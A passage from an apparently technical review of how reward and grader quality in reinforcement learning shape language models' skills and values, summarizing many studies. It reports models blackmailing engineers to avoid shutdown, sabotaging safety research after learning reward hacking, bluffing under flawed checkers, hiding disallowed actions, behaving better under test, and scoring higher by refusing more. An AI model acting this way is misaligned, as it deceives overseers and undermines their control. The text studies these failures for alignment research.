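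This noise did little harm because reversing a whole group's rewards exactly reverses its advantages. At 20% noise, Youden's index $J$ is still 0.6, so the average update is still in the right direction. Reversing the rewards of individual responses did more harm because it could change which responses in a group looked best. At a rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864 with individual rewards reversed, 0.891 with whole groups reversed, and 0.900 with no noise.

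Some of the improvement in every run may have come from better formatting. Responses without a proper code block received a penalty that the noise did not affect, and many early responses were cut off before they finished. The policy could therefore learn to produce complete programs even when the test results were unreliable.

Plesner and colleagues then replaced the tests with judges that predicted whether each test would pass. The policy's best score was 0.871 with a judge of 30 billion parameters and 0.704 with one of 4 billion. With the smaller judge, the policy's score peaked early and then declined, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising.

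Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges that were right 81% of the time or less made the policy worse than it was before training, while judges right at least 92% of the time improved it. At 20% noise, Plesner and colleagues' tests were effectively right only 80% of the time, yet the policy lost almost no performance. The tasks differed, but the contrast fits the view that an error's structure matters more than its rate.

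These experiments show that a policy can learn a skill from an inexact reward. They don't show how well the skill generalizes to other kinds of problems, because the test problems were the same kind as the training problems. A smaller check on science questions had the same limitation. Its best scores were 0.600 with accurate rewards and 0.603 with 30% noise.

### A judge with the answer key

*Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared rewards from an exact program with rewards from judges and tested the resulting policies on other benchmarks. The training questions came from college exams in at least 48 subjects, including medicine, law and economics, and each had an expert-written answer. The program gave a reward if the policy's final answer matched the expert's exactly. The judges read both answers, and the reward was their estimate of the probability that the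 policy's answer was correct.

One judge was a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. The other had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 160,000 of the larger judge's verdicts. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, then tested it on five mathematics benchmarks and three general ones without further training.

| Training reward | Mathematics average | General average |
|---|---|---|
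| None | 38.9% | 26.8% |
| Exact match | 49.6% | 31.7% |
| Judge, 72 billion parameters | 49.2% | 34.3% |
| Judge, 7 billion parameters | 50.6% | 34.0% |

Models trained with rewards from the judges did about as well in mathematics as those trained with rewards from the program, and scored more than two points higher on the general benchmarks. A reward therefore doesn't have to come from a program to produce skills that carry over.

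Accuracy may still matter, because the judges were probably more accurate than the program, which rejects correct answers that are worded differently. The larger judge agreed closely with GPT-4o and with human graders. Both judges compared each answer with the expert's, so they didn't have to determine the correct answer independently.

The rewards also differed in scale, since the program could give only 0 or 1 while the judges could give anything in between. On the exam questions themselves, the program's rewards led to a score of 26.3%. The smaller judge's rewards led to 28.1% when it was limited to 0 or 1 and 30.0% when it could give intermediate rewards, so about half of its advantage came from the finer scale. For the other benchmarks, the paper does not separate the effect of the finer scale from the effect of using a judge.

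The variety of subjects may have helped too. Hu and colleagues' policy got worse at general reasoning after training only on mathematics, while this policy improved on both kinds of benchmark after training on many subjects. But the studies used different starting models, and Hu and colleagues' general-reasoning policy got worse despite its broader data. Variety seems a promising explanation, but neither study varied it while keeping everything else the same.

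### When noise damages other abilities

The best evidence that inexact rewards can damage generalization comes from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of training on mathematics with grading errors. Gupta and Joshi report that without correction for these errors, the policy also lost abilities outside mathematics. Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell from 73.9 to 43.9.

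A loss of 30 points on an untrained subject is far larger than anything in Plesner and colleagues' sweep at 30% noise or less, and it would not have shown up in tests limited to the trained task. If such losses are typical, accurate rewards may matter less for learning a skill than for protecting the skills a model already has.

The result needs checking, though, because ARC-Challenge is one of the benchmarks on which Lyu found large changes in format. One model's reported gain of 30.6 points there shrank to 9.8 when the same program read both versions' answers. Cai and colleagues' experiments included errors that depended on a response's format, so the policy could have learned to write its answers differently without forgetting any science. Scoring the old responses with a second program would help show which happened. Llama models have also performed poorly with noise in other experiments,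 so a Qwen model might have lost much less.

### How much credit exact rewards deserve

How much exact rewards contribute depends on what the model learned earlier. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, correct rewards added 7.7 points beyond what random ones achieved, which is about a quarter of the total gain measured from the original baseline and about half measured from the higher one. For the Llama and OLMo models that random rewards didn't help, nearly all of the gain required information about which answers were right. For OLMo-2 early in pretraining, even that information helped little.

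Pretraining and mid-training therefore seem to largely determine what short reinforcement learning runs can achieve. In support, Lyu cites a study by Yue and colleagues, in which models trained on verifiable rewards did better than their base models when each had a few attempts at a problem, but worse when each had many. The training had made good answers more likely without extending the range of problems the models could solve. In that respect, training a skill can be like selecting a character the model already learned in pretraining.

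These results mostly concern improvement on the trained subject. The case for exactness is even weaker for transfer to other subjects. Su and colleagues' model judges matched or beat an exact checker, and Hu and colleagues found that transfer depended on how similar the subjects were. Cai and colleagues' result is the main evidence to the contrary.

Exact rewards may matter more in long training runs. Shao and colleagues trained for only 300 steps. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that trained models on a large set of problems with rewards based on the model's own judgment, such as agreement with its most common answer. All of these rewards led to collapse by about 1,000 steps. R1-Zero trained on rule-based rewards for about ten times as long. A reward that stays accurate for that long could build new skills, where short runs only bring out existing ones, and the new skills might generalize further.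 These transfer studies used small models, so they are a poor test of that possibility.

A skill, then, seems to need a reward that tracks correctness and resists exploitation throughout training. A checker can provide this, and so can a good model judge that is given an expert's answer. Judges of honesty or caution usually have no such answer, which may be a greater disadvantage than being models.

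## Whether reward quality predicts how values generalize

If grading errors make values narrow or brittle, a policy trained with a more accurate grader should behave better in situations unlike its training. A direct test would train several policies on the same value, using graders that differ only in accuracy, and compare them in unfamiliar situations. Most studies of how values generalize vary other things, such as the prompts, the responses or the documents used in earlier training. They show that trained values can generalize well beyond the training situations, and that several factors other than grader accuracy affect how far.

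### Health conversations that changed behaviour on code

The broadest evidence comes from OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. The researchers had a language model write conversations that each tested one of fifteen traits in one of twelve domains. A conversation about truthfulness might contain an unsupported medical claim, and one about planning for risk might involve a risky firmware update. Each conversation came with criteria for what a good response should do and which failures it should avoid. These conversations made up 5% of the trained model's data and none of the comparison model's.

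On new conversations about seven of the traits, the trained model scored 0.607 and the comparison model 0.406. Jagadeesh and colleagues then ran 53 evaluations unrelated to the training data, on subjects including deception, reward hacking, safety and health. The trained model did better on 44 of them, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 of the gains and three losses were statistically significant.

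In a stricter test, the researchers drew the whole 5% from health conversations and looked for effects elsewhere. This model beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, by 11.3 points on average. One of them tests whether a model cheats on impossible coding tasks, and the score there rose from 0.136 to 0.400, where a higher score means less cheating. When the researchers instead left out all health and science conversations, the model still improved on health and mental-health evaluations.

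A model that trains on medical conversations and then cheats less on code has learned something broader than medical habits. The persona account predicts this result, because a candid answer to a patient is evidence that the Assistant is honest in general. The result also rules out the strongest version of the claim about noisy judges, which is that values trained without an exact checker never generalize far beyond the training domain.

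### What the reward contributed

Jagadeesh and colleagues do not name the model that graded the training responses or report how accurate it was. The written criteria suggest that it graded against a rubric, and OpenAI had strong models available, but the result could have come from an excellent judge or a mediocre one.

One control does show that the reward mattered, not just the conversations used in training. The researchers trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following instead of the traits. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model rewarded for the traits improved on seven.

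This control changed the reward criteria but did not change how accurately the grader applied them. Even a grader that judged helpfulness perfectly might have taught the model very little about corrigibility. The comparison supports the idea that the choice of criteria affects how values generalize, but it does not show how much grader accuracy adds once the criteria are good.

### Refusals, separate runs and real users

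Some of the 44 gains may reflect caution more than honesty. The trained model refused 23.9% of prompts on the alignment evaluations, while the comparison model refused 13.2%. In everyday chat, they refused 2.7% and 1.5%. Because a refusal can score well on a test of misbehaviour, Jagadeesh and colleagues also compared the models on prompts that neither refused. The trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1.

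However, seven of those 20 evaluations test the trained traits themselves. The average gain is 0.199 on those seven and 0.061 on the other 13. With refusals removed, the difference is −0.003 on deception in the model's reasoning and +0.002 on scheming, which means covertly breaking rules or underperforming on purpose. The model may therefore have improved on these two tests largely by declining more tasks, although declining is sometimes the right response to such prompts, and removing refusals also changes which cases remain.

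The trained model also scored 7.1 points higher on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, although the new data consisted of conversations. The paper's error bars cover variation between test questions but not between training runs, so one run may have gone better than the other by chance. The helpfulness control was a separate run and showed no significant gain, so chance is less likely to be the full explanation.

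Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used prompts from real ChatGPT traffic or other production data. The trained model won 14 of them, but its average gain across the 16 was 3.6 points, which implies about 11.5 points on the other 37. Perhaps the real prompts left less room for improvement. The model may also behave better when a prompt looks like a test, a possibility Jagadeesh and colleagues do not rule out.

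The evaluations also overlap. Across 13 OpenAI models, scores on 33 alignment evaluations had an average correlation of 0.107. If the gains on all 53 evaluations were correlated to the same degree, the formula for averaging correlated errors implies that they would provide about as much information as eight independent tests. Jagadeesh and colleagues take the overlap as a hint that a few broad traits drive behaviour on many tests. If so, training those traits should have wide effects.

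### Resistance to pressure

To test for brittleness, the researchers began some conversations with instructions to play a careless and misleading medical adviser. On five health and mental-health evaluations, the comparison model's average score fell by nearly two thirds, from 0.395 to 0.144. The trained model's score fell by about a quarter, from 0.455 to 0.336. Instructions to play a careful adviser helped both models equally, so the training had not made the model ignore instructions in general.

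They also fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice and measured how far each score dropped:

| Evaluation | Drop without trait training | Drop with trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about the model's goals and values | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

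The model with trait training learned to give bad medical advice almost as readily as the model without it, but much less of the damage spread to other subjects. However, that second model had not been through this reinforcement learning run, and Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that any long run might have made good behaviour harder to dislodge. If so, the amount of training would explain the resistance, and reward quality would matter less. That would fit the earlier suggestion that weak judges make values brittle mainly because they force developers to stop training early.

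### Correct verdicts that taught little

Accurate grading can also fail to teach a value. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which a Claude model works as an autonomous agent and can reach its goal by doing something wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down or sabotaging a competitor's research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of the tests on average.

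The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas, collected Claude's responses and used a language model to remove those in which Claude misbehaved. They then trained Sonnet 4 to imitate the rest. In another version, they added instructions encouraging ethical reflection to the prompt, applied the same kind of filter, and deleted the instructions before training.

| Training examples | Tokens | Misbehaviour afterwards |
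|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Good behaviour with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Good behaviour with reasons, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Every example in the 15% run showed the model declining to do wrong, so the filter classified the behaviour correctly. The examples still taught little, because the filter passed responses whether the model had weighed the ethics or ignored the temptation. The drop from 15% to 3% came from better responses that had passed the same filter.

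Grader quality had some effect. When Kutasov and colleagues filtered with the preference model Anthropic used for RLHF, the results were worse than 15%. They believe this model was poor at identifying good behaviour in such dilemmas.

The advice data is the most striking case because the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, yet it worked as well as a set 28 times its size that closely resembled the test. Its quality depended on a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%. The rewriting relied on a model's judgment of what a good response contains, so a capable judge may help more by improving responses than by accepting or rejecting them.

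### What supervised runs can show about rewards

Most of these runs used imitation instead of reinforcement learning, but the two are related. Let $v(x,y)$ be 1 if the filter keeps response $y$ to prompt $x$ and 0 if it does not. Training on the kept responses moves the policy in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[v(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the policy that wrote them. Reinforcement learning with $v$ as the reward uses the same expression with $y$ drawn from the current policy $\pi$. At the first step the two policies are identical, so the directions are too. After that, reinforcement learning keeps grading new responses, and optimization pressure can carry the policy towards the judge's mistakes. Imitation never leaves the original set.

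The filtering experiment can therefore show how much a policy learns from a correct verdict, but not how it behaves after exploiting an incorrect one. The formula also applies only when the policy wrote the responses under the prompt it trains on, which was not true of the reasoned examples. Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects from using the same prompts in reinforcement learning with suitable rewards. They do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards in an environment that encourages it.

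### Where trained values stay narrow

After Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas built to resemble the test, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations very different from those dilemmas, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on the dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can make a problem harder to detect without doing much to fix it.

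They considered whether training had rewarded the bad behaviour in the earlier Claude 4 models, and concluded that the main cause was a gap in what safety training covered. Nearly all of that training consisted of chat without tools, so when a model acted as an agent, it drew on what pretraining had taught it about AIs in dramatic stories. Greenblatt instead puts most of the blame on training incentives, but for a different behaviour, overselling in later models.

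One reinforcement learning experiment supports the coverage explanation. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of tools and more varied instructions to ordinary safety prompts. The users' requests stayed the same, and the tools were never needed. Behaviour in the dilemmas improved somewhat faster with this added variety than with the plain prompts, although the researchers did not report improving the grader.

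Lindsey (2026), in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Lindsey's team studies models' internal workings, partly to find the causes of such behaviour and to predict how training will affect a model's alignment. These incidents show that value training can still fail, but the cause could be the graders, the data or the way models learn.

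### What the model learned earlier

Two models can learn different values from the same fine-tuning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a Llama model on different documents between pretraining and fine-tuning. One set of documents explained a liking for cream cheese over Brie as a preference for affordable things, and the other explained it as a preference for American things. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese preferences. Afterwards, the first copy favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

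The correct answers about cheese preferences fit both values, so a more accurate judge could not have determined which one a model learned. The same ambiguity arose with the agent that learned to run right instead of seeking the coin, but here the earlier documents influenced which value the model learned.

The same method had large effects on more serious behaviour. Li and colleagues tested two Qwen models on dilemmas like Anthropic's. Combining the documents with fine-tuning on simple conversations reduced misbehaviour from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Fine-tuning without the documents, on conversations that included reasoning, reduced it only to 48% and 14%. With far more fine-tuning data, the second model did about as well without the documents, so earlier learning may matter less when value training is extensive.

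OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a more negative result. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well, and a second copy on documents about AIs that choose badly. A third copy received neither set of documents. They then trained all three on mathematics, coding and reasoning with verifiable rewards, but gave them no safety training.

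On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the three models scored in the expected order. Whether the documents described good or bad AIs made little difference on most of the seven chat evaluations, and on one, the model trained on the documents about bad AIs behaved better. On tests of agents, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

These results conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI left out the value training that such documents might prepare a model for, and Li and colleagues also found that documents alone worked much less well than documents combined with value training. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, the benefits of documents about Claude's constitution lasted through reinforcement learning that targeted harmlessness. OpenAI also used fictional scenarios rather than explanations of a particular model's values.

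OpenAI also found that scores on every chat evaluation except blackmail improved during the reinforcement learning, even though the rewards covered only reasoning tasks. Better reasoning may have helped the models identify what a good response required, or detect that they were being tested. Training on mostly exact rewards for skills changed the measured values more than the documents did.

A much simpler experiment shows that exact rewards don't remove the influence of earlier training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 small agents to find coloured shapes in mazes. An agent earned 1 for reaching the right object and lost 0.1 for every other move, so the reward contained no errors. Some agents trained on one object and others on two in succession. The researchers then offered the agents 276 pairs of objects, including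 colours and shapes they had never seen.

In about 90% of new pairs, giving each object a single score predicted which of the two an agent would choose more often. The agents generalized more by shape than by colour. After training on a second goal, they were still somewhat drawn to features that only the first goal had. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents learned to value the new feature less, so reversing the order of training could change what an agent sought. These agents were far simpler than language models, but they show that even with a perfect reward, an agent's goals in new situations can depend on which features stand out and what it learned first.

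### Predicting which values spread

If the grader's accuracy is not the only influence on how values generalize, a developer might predict generalization better from something else. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) looked for a better predictor in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, using 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. They trained separate copies of four open models, each on one value, either by imitation or directly on preference comparisons. They then tested each copy on thousands of scenarios in which two values lead to different actions.

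Suppose a model acts on some value in a fraction $a$ of the relevant scenarios before training on a different value, and $a'$ afterwards. The researchers measured the effect as

$$G = \begin{cases}\dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a' \ge a,\\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a.\end{cases}$$

If training on patience raises honest choices from 60% to 80%, $G$ is 0.5, because training closes half the remaining gap to 100%. If training instead lowers them from 60% to 30%, a loss of half, $G$ is −0.5.

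Similar descriptions barely predicted whether values would spread to each other. The rank correlation between description similarity and the measured effects was only 0.05. Comparing the model's internal activity while it applied each value worked much better, and the best such measures had a correlation of 0.45. No measure that treats the effect of one value on another as the same in both directions could have exceeded about 0.89.

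Similar internal patterns also predicted robustness. Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen model on each of 64 sets of six values, then inserted a reply that violated the values and checked whether the model kept violating them. Models trained on sets with more similar internal patterns resisted better, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the descriptions had no clear relationship with robustness.

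The study used the same training method and labelling procedure for every value, so differences in grader strength are unlikely to have caused the pattern. Labels could still have been more accurate for some values than others, and the study did not compare its predictor with label accuracy. A correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in ranks. None of the models were trained by reinforcement learning against a judge, so exploitation of the judge might add variation that these measures would miss.

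Broad generalization is not always a sign that value training went well, because training on good values can also generalize in unwanted ways. Liu and colleagues cite one study in which training for empathy made models more likely to promote conspiracy theories, and another in which training on several beneficial values made them more sycophantic.

### A checker that teaches bluffing

A checker that never misreads anything can still train a model to be dishonest. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) asked models whether a program was correct. A model could answer "buggy" and give an input on which the program fails, which a checker can confirm, or answer "correct", which tests can never fully confirm. The reward was $r$ for a valid counterexample and $b$ for any claim that a program was correct. A model could therefore bluff by calling a buggy program correct, and it would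 always receive $b$.

Let $p$ be the chance that a model's counterexample works. An honest attempt earns $pr$ on average, and a bluff earns $b$. In a group containing both, GRPO subtracts the same average from each, so training favours honesty when

$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1.$$

One coding model produced valid counterexamples 73.5% of the time. With $r = 1$, raising the reward for a bluff from 0.6 to 0.8 lowers the ratio from 1.23, which favours honesty, to 0.92, which favours bluffing. The researchers tested the rule on programs, logic puzzles and school mathematics, where "I don't know" replaced the bluff. Honesty had not collapsed by the end of any run with a ratio above 1.

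Real training departs from this rule because both sides of the comparison change. On programs that really are correct, the answer "correct" is honest, and rewarding it makes the model likelier to say the same about buggy ones. Bottman and Oblomkov include this as a term $\kappa$ and replace $p$ with $\tilde p$, the success rate on items where the model still gives both answers. A step then increases honesty when

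$$\frac{\tilde p\,r}{b} > 1 + \kappa.$$

The extra term shrinks as the model settles on the right answer for correct programs, so runs just above the threshold drifted towards bluffing before recovering.

The success rate can also rise during training, but only if the reward depends on whether the attempts work. To show this, the researchers compared the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, at the model's original success rate, so the expected reward was the same at the start. On one set of logic puzzles with a ratio of 0.95, all four runs with the checker recovered and ended 68% to 85% honest, while all four with the lottery collapsed. This is rare direct evidence that a more informative reward can protect a value. The protection was weaker in three runs on harder puzzles with a ratio of 0.92, which ended only 20% to 47% honest.

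Increasing the reward for honesty didn't always help either. At a ratio of 3, two coding models called about half of the correct programs buggy. Starting with a large reward and then reducing it worked better. On the harder puzzles, models trained this way stayed at least 67% honest at the same final ratio of 0.92. As with the maze agents, behaviour under a given reward depended on earlier training.

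The collapsed models still had the knowledge to tell the two cases apart, at least on the easier logic puzzles. There, a simple classifier fitted to the model's internal activity before training could still detect the truth after honesty collapsed. The models had lost the tendency to report what they knew, which makes this a failure of values in a task with an exact checker.

Bottman and Oblomkov built the flaw deliberately, and running hidden tests would have caught the bluffs about code. But developers face the same problem whenever training rewards a claim that the checker can't confirm. The honesty scores come from new examples of the trained tasks, so they don't show whether a model that bluffs about programs would also bluff about medical results.

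### When reward hacking spreads

Some evidence shows reward hacking spreading to other behaviour. Jagadeesh and colleagues describe a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who first taught models facts about reward hacking and then trained them in environments that rewarded it. The models learned to exploit the reward, and at about the same point in training they began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety research.

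This supports the weakest step in the argument about noisy judges, that learning to exploit a grader leads a model to acquire a broader motive. A checker would offer no protection if its flaws rewarded hacking. But the model had already been taught about hacking, which may have made the effect stronger than in an ordinary model.

The spread also depends on how the training instructions present the hacking. Researchers have found that instructing a model to misbehave during training makes it less likely to misbehave later without such instructions. MacDiarmid and colleagues reduced the wider effects of reward hacking in a similar way, and the insecure-code experiments showed the same pattern. A grader can therefore make the same mistakes and reward the same behaviour but produce different values, so its error rate, or even a full list of its exploitable errors, is not enough to explain how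 values generalize.

### Judges on both sides of the test

Model judges often score the evaluations as well as the training, and they can share faults. Suppose training makes a policy 5 percentage points more honest and also leads it to add empty disclaimers to 40% more of its responses. If the evaluation judge wrongly gives each disclaimer 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 1, the measured gain is

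$$0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.13,$$

or 13 points instead of 5. A weak training judge probably encourages more disclaimers than a strong one. The shared fault would then raise the weak judge's policy most and hide the difference that the experiment was supposed to find.

Evaluating with a different model from the one that supplied the reward helps only if the two make different mistakes. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), a Llama model with 8 billion parameters supplied the training reward and GPT-4.1-mini scored the evaluations. To check both judges, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 regrade 3,300 responses and compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Claude's agreement with the training judge was 0.438, and its agreement with GPT-4.1-mini on one of the evaluation scores was 0.745.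 Ignoring ties, Claude ordered about 72% of pairs the same way as the training judge and 87% the same way as GPT-4.1-mini on that score.

The closer agreement may not be due entirely to the larger model. The training judge had to take a user's view, but its instructions described that user's wishes in a single sentence, which left much open to interpretation. Vague criteria can make two good judges disagree, so comparisons of judge strength need to keep the criteria fixed.

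None of these studies used judges that differed only in strength to train policies on a value, then measured that value in unfamiliar situations. The experiments with weak and strong rubric judges came close, but their training tasks were in medicine and science. A suitable experiment would use the same starting model, conversations and criteria for every judge, and repeat each run several times.

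It would also need some evaluations that don't rely on a judge. Impossible coding tasks are a good candidate because a model can pass their tests only by cheating. Results on these tasks are mixed so far. The health-trained model improved greatly on one version, but in a separate evaluation, the model trained on all domains misbehaved at a similar rate to its comparison model (49.7% versus 47.3%).

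Training length also complicates the comparison between weak and strong judges. If every policy trains for the same number of steps, the weak judge's policy may be past its peak while the strong judge's is still improving. If each policy stops at its own peak, the strong judge's policy will usually have trained longer. Running both comparisons would separate the harm from exploiting a weak judge from the effect of having to stop early.
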